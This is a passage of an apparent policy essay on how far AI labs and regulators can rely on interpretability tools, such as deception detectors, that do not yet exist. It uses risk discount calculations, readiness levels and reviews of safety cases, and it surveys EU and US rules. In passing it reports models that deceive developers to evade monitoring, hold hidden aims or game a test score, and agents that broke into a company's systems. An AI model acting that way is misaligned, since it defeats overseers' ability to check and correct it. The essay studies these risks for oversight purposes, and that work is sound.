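A common reply to the critics is that nobody will pay for a tool unless someone first says it is possible, and this has some support. American spending on seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s because officials wanted to monitor a test ban. Edwards and colleagues argue that companies won't build enough carbon removal to learn how to do it well unless they expect demand to grow. But bold promises can also raise money for something that doesn't work, as the Human Brain Project showed.

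The reply justifies funding the research, but not releasing a model on the assumption that the research will succeed. In climate policy, Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* that governments set separate requirements for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that progress on removal can't excuse slower cuts. A developer could likewise commit money to interpretability while releasing a model only if its existing safeguards are sufficient.

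### What refusing would cost

That arrangement works only if the existing safeguards are good enough. Anderson and Peters could tell governments to ignore carbon removal because efficiency and renewable energy already worked, often at little cost. AI developers have no safeguard with a similar record on models much more capable than today's. If a reviewer rejects a forecast about interpretability but accepts a forecast that today's monitoring will keep working, the plan still relies on evidence that nobody has.

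If nothing available is good enough, refusing to count on the tool means going without the model's benefits until the tool exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would save a million lives a year through better medicine. Releasing it without the tool carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and with the tool the risk is 0.1%. Waiting prevents 7.2 million expected deaths, so waiting is worthwhile if the tool arrives within about seven years. If the risk without the tool were only 0.2%, waiting would be worthwhile for less than ten months.

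Competition could change the answer. Suppose that if the developer waits, a rival may take the lead and release a model with a 3% risk of catastrophe. Leaving the benefits aside, and assuming that going ahead would keep the rival from releasing its model, the comparison is:

risk if the developer goes ahead = 1%

risk if it waits = 0.1% × (1 − *q*) + 3% × *q*

Here *q* is the chance that the rival takes over. Waiting is safer if *q* is below about 31%. But if the rival would release its model whatever the developer did, going ahead would expose people to both models, for a total risk of about 4%, compared with about 3.1% for waiting. So a company that cites careless rivals as a reason to release its model has to show both that they are careless and that its own release would stop or delay theirs. Companies that make this argument seldom explain how it would.

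### Stopping until someone understands

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people, because they think nobody understands such systems well enough to control them. They do not expect interpretability to make the present approach safe. Segerie cites three of Yudkowsky's reasons. Training a model against an interpretability tool also trains it toward reasoning the tool can't detect. People can't tell from a powerful system's output whether the consequences will be good. And the system may use concepts that people don't have.

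Their position avoids the problem of relying on a rival's behaviour, since a halt would apply to everyone. But it assumes that governments can agree on a halt and enforce it. The Soviet Union used the informal moratorium on nuclear tests to prepare its next series of tests. Governments could monitor a halt by tracking the chips AI developers need, as Baker has proposed, but no country has yet tried this on the scale required.

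Another objection is that nobody knows when the halt should end. Officials would have to judge whether researchers understood a model well enough, again without ground truth, so a halt "until we understand" could last indefinitely. A halt would also keep interpretability researchers from studying behaviour that appears only in newer models, though today's models would give them enough unexplained behaviour to work on for years.

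The most important disagreement is about the size of the risk. In the example above, a 1% risk justified waiting about seven years. If the risk were 90%, as people closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view might say, the same calculation would justify waiting about 700 years. Segerie proposed waiting a couple of decades and then reconsidering, which makes sense for a risk of a few per cent.

### Which facts would settle it?

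People who agree on how good today's interpretability tools are can still disagree about what to do, because they answer the questions in this table differently.

| Question | Answer that favours going ahead | Answer that favours waiting | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the model to cause a catastrophe without the tool? | Well under 1% | Several per cent or more | Mostly expert judgement |
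| Will existing safeguards work on stronger models? | Yes, with a known margin | No, or nobody can tell | Written reasoning is getting less informative, and the others have no long record |
| Would going ahead stop a less careful rival? | Yes | No, the rival would release its model anyway | Companies assert it more often than they show it |
| Does expecting the tool reduce work on other safeguards? | No | Yes | Signs of it among new researchers in 2023, but not in Anthropic's 2025 plans |

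Developers could easily answer the last question by publishing how much they spend on each kind of safeguard. They can also keep testing their existing safeguards on each new model before relying on them. The chance that a model is dangerous is the hardest to establish, because measuring it properly would require much the same interpretability tool that has yet to be built.

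## How much credit should a lab give to a tool it does not have?

The right amount of credit depends on what the lab is about to do. A forecast that the tool will work can be a good reason to fund research, and part of the reason for taking a step the lab can still reverse. But before a lab releases a model or does anything else it can't undo, it should take credit only for safeguards it has already demonstrated. Ignoring the forecast at that point sacrifices less than it seems to, because a forecast that properly allows for failure seldom lowers the estimated risk by much.

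### A different rule for each decision

A lab can base research funding on expected value, which is the benefit of success multiplied by its probability. It can fund a tool without believing the tool will probably work, since a failure would put nobody in more danger.

The main objection is that the same money could improve a safeguard that already works. Suppose a model has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a future detector has a 24% chance of removing four-fifths of that risk. On average, the detector would remove 0.96 percentage points of risk. A monitoring upgrade that was certain to remove a quarter of the risk would remove 1.25 points. If the two cost the same and the lab could afford only one, it should choose the upgrade. Expected value is still the right test, but the lab has to apply it to improvements in existing safeguards as well as to future tools.

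A lab can base a reversible step partly on a forecast if there is a hold point ahead. For example, it could start building a data centre for a model that it does not yet know how to check, because an empty data centre is harmless. The forecast justifies only the expense of starting, so the lab's existing safeguards must be good enough for everything that happens before the hold point.

American weapons programmes have a hold point of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes it in its guide to assessing new technology, the *TRA Guide* (2020). By law, a major programme could not enter full development until an official certified, after an independent review, that its technology had worked in a relevant environment. If the technology is not ready, GAO advises managers to use a mature alternative, discuss changing the requirements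 with the users, or keep developing it. An AI lab could likewise rely on its existing safeguards, release a weaker or more restricted model, or wait.

Justice Douglas's worry about momentum is the best argument against this rule, and recent weapons programmes give it some support. The Defense Department has a fast route for projects that should take no more than five years. The route is not meant for programmes focused mainly on developing technology, but the department's policy does not clearly require programmes to start with mature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. A vaguely worded hold point will not stop much, so a lab should write down what evidence it needs and who will judge it before spending the money. The project should stop by default if the evidence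 does not arrive. The hold point should also come early, while the lab has less to lose by stopping.

For a release or an irreversible step, the lab should give a future tool no credit. The lab may be unable to correct a mistake, other people will bear most of the harm, and the lab profits from believing its own forecast. A safeguard should count as demonstrated only if it has worked on this model, for the job that the safety case gives it.

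This rule discards information. Any chance that a tool will arrive and work lowers the expected risk, and a lab that ignores this may hold back a useful model for too long. How much that matters depends on the size of the discount.

### Discounting a promised tool

Take the model with a 5% risk again. The lab wants to release it now and add the detector before the most dangerous uses begin. The detector would catch 80% of the risk, so the plan treats it as certain and reports:

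5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

But three things have to go right. In this invented example, the tool has a 0.6 chance of arriving in time and a 0.5 chance of working on this model. There is also a 0.8 chance that the lab will use it and act on what it finds. Together:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

expected risk = 5% × (1 − 0.24 × 0.8) = about 4%

So the expected risk is about 4%, four times the plan's headline figure of 1%. That 4% is an average of two outcomes: a 24% chance that the tool helps and the risk falls to 1%, and a 76% chance that it does not help and the risk stays at 5%.

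The estimated chance that the tool arrives in time is probably too high. If it were 37.5%, as in the simple race between the tool and the need for it, the expected risk would be 4.4%.

The chance that the lab will use the tool and act on its results is the easiest to forget. For example, OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A lab can also explain away an alarm, as Laken did when Semrau failed his second brain scan.

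The calculation also shows that a lab loses little by following the strict rule. Even a perfect tool can't reduce the expected risk by a larger share than its chance of helping. A perfect detector with a 24% chance of helping would reduce a 5% risk only to 3.8%. The expected risk would fall tenfold only if the tool's chance of helping, multiplied by the share of the risk it would then remove, were at least 0.9.

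So counting the forecast at its proper value would change the decision only when the risk was just above the threshold. A risk of 0.12%, for instance, would fall to 0.097%, just below the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues used as an example. Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe precisely enough for that difference to mean anything. Giving the forecast no credit also removes the lab's temptation to change 0.6 to 0.95 when a release date is near.

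If a tool were almost certain to work but still years away, the rule might force a lab to do without a valuable model for all that time. No tool for ruling out deception is in that position today.

### Why the three chances are not independent

Multiplying the three chances is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions were met. The 0.5 must be the chance that the tool works on this model, given that it arrived in time. If a lab asks three experts for three separate estimates, they probably won't make those assumptions.

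The most important connection is the speed of AI progress. If AI advances quickly, the lab needs the tool sooner, so it is less likely to arrive in time. The tool is also less likely to work, because the lab's model will be less like the models researchers tested it on. Suppose slower and faster progress are equally likely, and faster progress also makes the model more dangerous.

| | Slower AI progress | Faster AI progress | Average |
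|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arrives in time | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tool works on this model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lab uses it and acts on it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Risk without the tool | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected risk | 1.1% | 7.7% | 4.4% |

The average for each separate chance is the same as before, but the chance that all three go right rises from 0.24 to 0.31, because they tend to go right together when AI progress is slow. However, the tool now gives most of its protection when the model is least dangerous, so the overall expected risk is higher than in the first calculation. If AI advances quickly, the risk is almost eight times the plan's headline figure.

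Competition might make this worse, since a lab under pressure from rivals is probably less likely to act on an alarm. Backup plans have the same problem. A lab that counts on three future tools in case two fail should ask whether fast progress would make all three late.

### How ready is the tool?

A lab can start its estimates by looking at how developed the tool already is. Engineers often describe this with technology readiness levels, a scale first used by NASA. The descriptions in the middle column come from the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which is based on GAO's guide. The right-hand column lists what each level might mean for a deception detector.

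| Level | Standard description | Possible equivalent for a deception detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Activations differ between honest and dishonest answers |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Researchers propose a way to use the difference |
| 3 | Critical function or proof of concept | It separates lies from truth in a simple test |
| 4 | Component validation in a laboratory | It finds one kind of planted flaw in a small model |
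| 5 | Laboratory-scale validation | It finds many kinds of planted flaw |
| 6 | Pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment | It works on a leading model doing realistic tasks |
| 7 | Full-scale prototype in a relevant environment | It works throughout a trial of a leading model |
| 8 | Test and demonstration of the completed system | Researchers have measured its miss rate on natural deception |
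| 9 | System operations | It has a record of catching deception in models people use |

GAO generally considers a technology mature enough for product development at level 7.

Three interpretability methods show how awkward the scale can be to apply. The steering vector that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading test score is at about level 7 for that job. Tools that put activations into words are at least as high for raising alarms, since Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But they are at about level 4 for showing that a model has no hidden aim, because auditors using one of these tools found a planted motive in only 12–15% of attempts. Complete reverse-engineering is at level 2 or 3, since researchers have explained some isolated behaviours but never a whole leading model. Others could reasonably rate any of these a level or two higher or lower.

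The difference between raising alarms and clearing a model matters most, because a lab could truthfully call its tool "level 7" for one job in a safety case that needs it for another, at which it is only at level 4. The level of ordinary software also depends on the job. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested 16 language-processing tools on aircraft maintenance records and rated them all at level 1 or 2, including spaCy, which is widely used. Some tools were outdated or hard to install, but most rated low because they did badly on the unfamiliar text.

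Readiness levels also rest on the assumption that a technology stays ready. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They were writing about military systems, but a deception detector faces the same problem whenever a lab replaces the model it analyzes. The detector might immediately drop from level 7 to level 5 even though nobody has changed it.

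The scale does not measure how hard the next level will be, either. GAO describes separate scales for that, including one that rates difficulty from 1 to 5. A car part usually needs more testing to get from level 7 to level 8, while a deception detector can't get there until somebody solves the ground-truth problem.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, propose a nine-level scale for rating AI systems, which would help with this. It caps a system's rating based on, among other things, whether the necessary data exists and how good it is. A detector with excellent engineering but no confirmed examples of deception could then get only a low rating, however many planted flaws it had found.

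### What happened to similar projects?

The people working on a project usually forecast its completion by listing the remaining steps and estimating how long each will take. The 1981 legal test for diesel filters works this way too. Such forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because they leave out unforeseen problems. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed an alternative called reference class forecasting from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable past projects, finds out how they went, including the failures, and uses that record as the starting estimate. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the new project.

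Weapons programmes are a useful comparison because GAO has recorded how mature their technology was when they began. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a review of 52 weapons systems, found that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% over the first full estimate in programmes that started with immature technology, and by 4.8% in those that started with mature technology.

| Product | Level of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
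|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Anti-armour weapon | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes communications satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

These figures do not prove that immature technology caused all the trouble, because ambitious programmes are more likely both to use new technology and to go wrong for other reasons. GAO notes that changes in the Comanche's scope and funding contributed to its problems. But more recent programmes show a similar pattern. The F-15EX fighter entered the Defense Department's fast route with technology at level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. Seven of eight programmes still on that route had immature technology in 2026.

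Suppose a lab predicts that a deception detector will be ready at the end of 2030, four years from now. It would arrive in mid-2033 if it were late by the same proportion as the anti-armour weapon, and in autumn 2035 if it were late by the same proportion as the Comanche.

Even that may be too generous, because engineers can at least tell whether a helicopter flies. A closer comparison might be forecasts that someone would solve a hard scientific or technical problem by a given date.

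| Forecast | Due | What existed by then | When the full result arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killian, 1959: research will let a seismic network identify 5-kiloton tests | 1962 | Good detection, but unreliable identification | Late 1960s |
| EPA, 1972: new cars can emit 90% less unburned fuel | 1975 | Catalytic converters, under weaker limits | 1980 |
| EPA, 1980: diesel cars can have durable soot filters | 1985 | Filters on two Mercedes models, soon withdrawn | 2000s |
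| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984: a waste repository will open | 2007–2009 | Nothing | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Markram, 2009: a simulated human brain is possible within ten years | 2019 | Models of small regions | Not by 2023 |

Three of the five produced something useful, but none produced the full result on time. A partial result is worth much less in a tool that has to rule out deception than in a car exhaust.

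Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people tend to remember forecasts that went badly. The choice of comparison group is the weakest part of the method, because an optimistic lab could choose AI benchmarks instead, which models have often beaten sooner than experts expected. The lab should choose its comparison group before looking at the results, and also publish the estimate from at least one group with a lower success rate. If the lab still estimates 0.6, it should explain why its project is more likely to succeed than the five in the table.

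The exact chance that the tool arrives in time may not matter much for the release decision. Cutting it from 0.6 to 0.2 in the original calculation raises the expected risk only from about 4% to 4.7%, and both are far above the 1% in the plan.

### Recording what is missing

Safety engineers can keep an overall figure from hiding a gap like this by recording each specific doubt, or "defeater", that could undermine an argument. Engineers using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, aim to ensure that "no credible doubts remain that could change the conclusion". If they can't resolve a doubt, they have to assess the remaining risk, tell the people responsible, and get them to accept it.

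The lack of a deception detector is a defeater (a reason for doubt) for any claim that depends on one. A forecast that the detector will be built does not resolve the doubt, because the doubt is about the model the lab wants to release now. The lab should record the risk as estimated without the tool, 5% in the example, and name the person who accepts it. The forecast can go in a separate research plan.

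*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reviewers looking for defeaters in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that a model would need a basic awareness of its situation to do this, and would have to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled people. The company's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

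Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. Two software failures caused serious damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers also judged that Gemini's test results moderately supported the claim that it did badly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

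Google DeepMind itself listed some defeaters (reasons its argument might fail), which is more than most developers do. But it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. A lab could make the same mistake with a missing tool by listing it as a limitation without changing its risk estimate.

The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to approve Gemini or had published it only as research. They still held the case to the standard of a real release decision. They also concluded that black-box tests alone can't justify such a decision when the stakes are high, which is unwelcome for anyone who hopes to do without interpretability.

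The reviewers tried to weigh the evidence by comparing how likely it would be if each claim were true and if it were false, but they reported only verbal ratings because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The same caution applies to the discount calculation. A lab can use it to show that 1% is far too low, but should not present 4.04% as a measurement.

Feakins and two co-authors criticise AI safety cases more broadly for starting too late. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. The three argue that AI developers tend to finish a model, test it, and then explain why the results are acceptable. They warn that a case written at the end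 can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

If a lab started its safety case before training, it would have a proper place to list future tools. It could record the stage by which it will need a deception detector, who is building the detector, and where the hold point is. If the detector were late, the lab would find out while it could still change the model's design or training. Readers could mistake these plans for evidence, so each entry needs a clear label showing whether the safeguard exists and what it has done on this model.

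None of this helps if whoever approves the release does not understand the document. Barrett and colleagues worry about this because labs make decisions quickly and increasingly use AI to write the paperwork. In August 2026 they proposed that decision-makers sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. Signers would back this up by showing they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also list what they don't understand and whether those gaps matter.

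The method also involves identifying simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. One such simplification is treating the three chances as independent. This is good enough for rejecting the 1% figure, but not for deciding whether three future tools can back each other up.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. For a plan that counts on a future tool, a good first test question would be what the risk is if the tool never arrives. In the example, the correct answer is 5%, and an executive who answers 1% is not ready to approve the release.

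## What should regulators ask of plans that depend on future tools?

Regulators should let developers plan around future tools, but make them justify each release with safeguards that already work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. California mainly requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. None of the three specifically requires developers to say which parts of a plan depend on an unproven tool.

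### What the rules require

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats plans and release decisions differently. A developer's general framework may describe "implemented and planned" safeguards. But the developer may keep developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case safeguards fail. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that explanation.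 The report covers safeguards already in place separately from those the developer intends to add to future models.

On the natural reading of the Code, a developer can't justify a release with a tool that doesn't exist. The Code is less clear about a tool that exists but that nobody has validated. Developers have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but they set those criteria themselves, so a developer could still rely too heavily on a detector with an unknown miss rate.

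California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model, but the law sets no acceptable level of risk. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that reasonably expected to have a detector by 2027, and said so, would probably not be breaking the law if the detector was never built.

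The governor signed the final amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act largely repeats the duties in California's law, but it creates an office that can add reporting requirements. A developer that breaks its own framework could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

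| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer show that the risk is acceptable now? | May it cite planned safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, by criteria it sets and justifies | In its general plan, but apparently not to justify a release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but it must summarise its risk assessment | Yes, if it does not mislead |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, as in California | Yes, as in California, though the new office could require more detail |

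Both state laws also require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, but developers can only report deception they detect.

### Proposals in Washington

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports interpretability research. That is the mildest kind of reliance.

Congress has been considering stronger measures. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require independent safety audits and override state laws on model development for three years, Semafor reported. The draft's rules on published frameworks closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought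 it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report such a risk.

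The Anthropic draft and the EU Code treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If no tool can detect whether a model has dangerous hidden aims, that uncertainty counts against release under the Code, because the developer has to justify going ahead. It would favour release under the draft, because nobody could show that the danger was imminent.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic’s draft AI bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company’s head of federal affairs said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to become law, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*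 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Should the law require interpretability tests?

In April 2025 Amodei argued that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models with interpretability tools, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted governments to first make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones were behaving responsibly.

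He was right that the law should not require a particular method. A law written that month might have required sparse autoencoders, which often did worse than simpler methods in Google DeepMind's work. California has since adopted much of his proposal, but neither state law requires developers to say how they use interpretability. Anthropic itself now wants more than disclosure. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

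Regulators could instead require a result and let developers choose the method. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code in roughly these terms. Companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must then stay below that level. Amodei's objection doesn't apply to such a rule, because the law need not mention interpretability.

A required result is useful only if somebody can measure it. American regulators could set limits for car exhaust before anyone knew how to meet them, because they could measure what came out of the pipe. Nobody can yet measure hidden misalignment. If a law capped its probability at 0.1%, regulators would have to either block every highly capable model or accept figures they couldn't check.

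A workable rule would therefore combine the two ideas. Developers would choose how to gather evidence and disclose what they have, and any gap would count against release.

### Five possible requirements

The easiest requirement to meet would be for developers to disclose every unproven tool that a plan depends on. For each one, the developer would say whether the tool exists, which models it has worked on, and what the estimated risk is without it. This should add little work, because the developer needs that risk estimate for its own decision. New York's office could probably ask for this disclosure under its existing powers once the law takes effect. Developers are likely to answer vaguely, for example by promising that interpretability will add "further assurance". Asking for a separate risk estimate makes that harder, but a developer could still overstate how well its other safeguards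 work. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, so the regulator would need the full version.

A regulator could also require a date and a fallback for each missing tool. The Code already calls for developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. If a developer expects such a model in 2027 and the tool in 2030, it needs another safeguard for three years, or it must hold the model back. However, some developers may stop announcing ambitious goals for fear of missing them. Developers may also keep postponing the dates, as happened with the American nuclear waste repository. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fallback should therefore begin on the original date, even if the developer has since announced a later one.

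Hold points would put more pressure on developers, especially if someone outside the company had to accept the evidence. Under the Code, the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. One hold point should come before extensive internal use. Hold points are probably the most burdensome of the five requirements, because they can delay a model. Officials might also give in to the momentum that Justice Douglas feared for reactors, so they should set the pass mark before training starts.

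If a tool exists but nobody knows its miss rate, outsiders could plant flaws in some copies of the developer's model, leave others alone, and ask the developer's team to use the tool to identify the altered copies. By the earlier sample-size formula, the team would have to test 59 independent flawed models and catch every one to show a miss rate below 5%. The outsiders would need a lot of computing power and close access to the model, perhaps on the company's premises to protect the weights. A good score might still mean only that the tool finds planted flaws. The testers' independence matters too. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

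Finally, credit for a tool could expire whenever the developer trains a new model, so the developer would have to test the tool again before using it in another safety case. A developer that trains four new models a year would need 236 flawed copies annually for the test above, although automation should reduce the work. Developers might avoid the rule by calling a new model an update. SB 53 makes this easier, because each developer's framework describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

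The Code is more lenient with similar models. A developer can skip some of the work if a model scores no higher than an approved one on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for dangers that depend mostly on ability, such as help with making weapons. But two models can have the same scores and different hidden aims, and the developer could still skip the work if nobody had detected the difference.

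Politics may decide which of these becomes law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice had passed, while the strictest had made little progress. Disclosure therefore has the best chance of passing, and hold points probably have the worst.

### What METR found in a risk report

A review by METR shows why somebody should check what developers disclose. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

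METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to just under 50%, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" would not show that the risk is very low.

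Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the others, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic had also told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, which might have influenced their answers.

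METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could still speed up research dramatically, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else.

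The same mistake is easy to make with a deception detector, although the survey was not about interpretability. If nobody knows the detector's miss rate, a clean scan is as hard to interpret as an answer of "below 50%". A regulator who checked only that the developer had run the scan would overlook this problem.

### Could a regulator do the same?

METR needed material that the public never saw, including the survey questions and an internal review. The EU's AI Office has the best chance of getting similar evidence. Under the Code, it receives full reports on each model, with at least five random samples from every relevant test and more if it asks. California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but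 the final law does not require them.

For interpretability, regulators would also need a way to run the tool or watch someone else run it. The Code gives outside evaluators access to released models and the models' written reasoning, but the provision does not specifically mention activations.

Regulators would not need many staff to review documents. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing one argument from each of five developers four times a year would take 80 person-months, or about seven full-time reviewers. Testing the tools would take many more people. New York can charge large developers for the cost of its office, so money need not be the main obstacle. Hiring may be harder, because the companies the office regulates want the same experts.

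Reviews can also be too slow to influence a release. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. By then Anthropic had also written a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review did not cover. A regulator that wanted to influence a release would have to start its review while the developer was still training the model.

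Outside review also depends largely on the developer's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review for the August 2026 risk report but had not used it. A regulator could hire a group like METR to do the technical work, but the regulator should choose the reviewers itself and give the developer no veto over what they publish.
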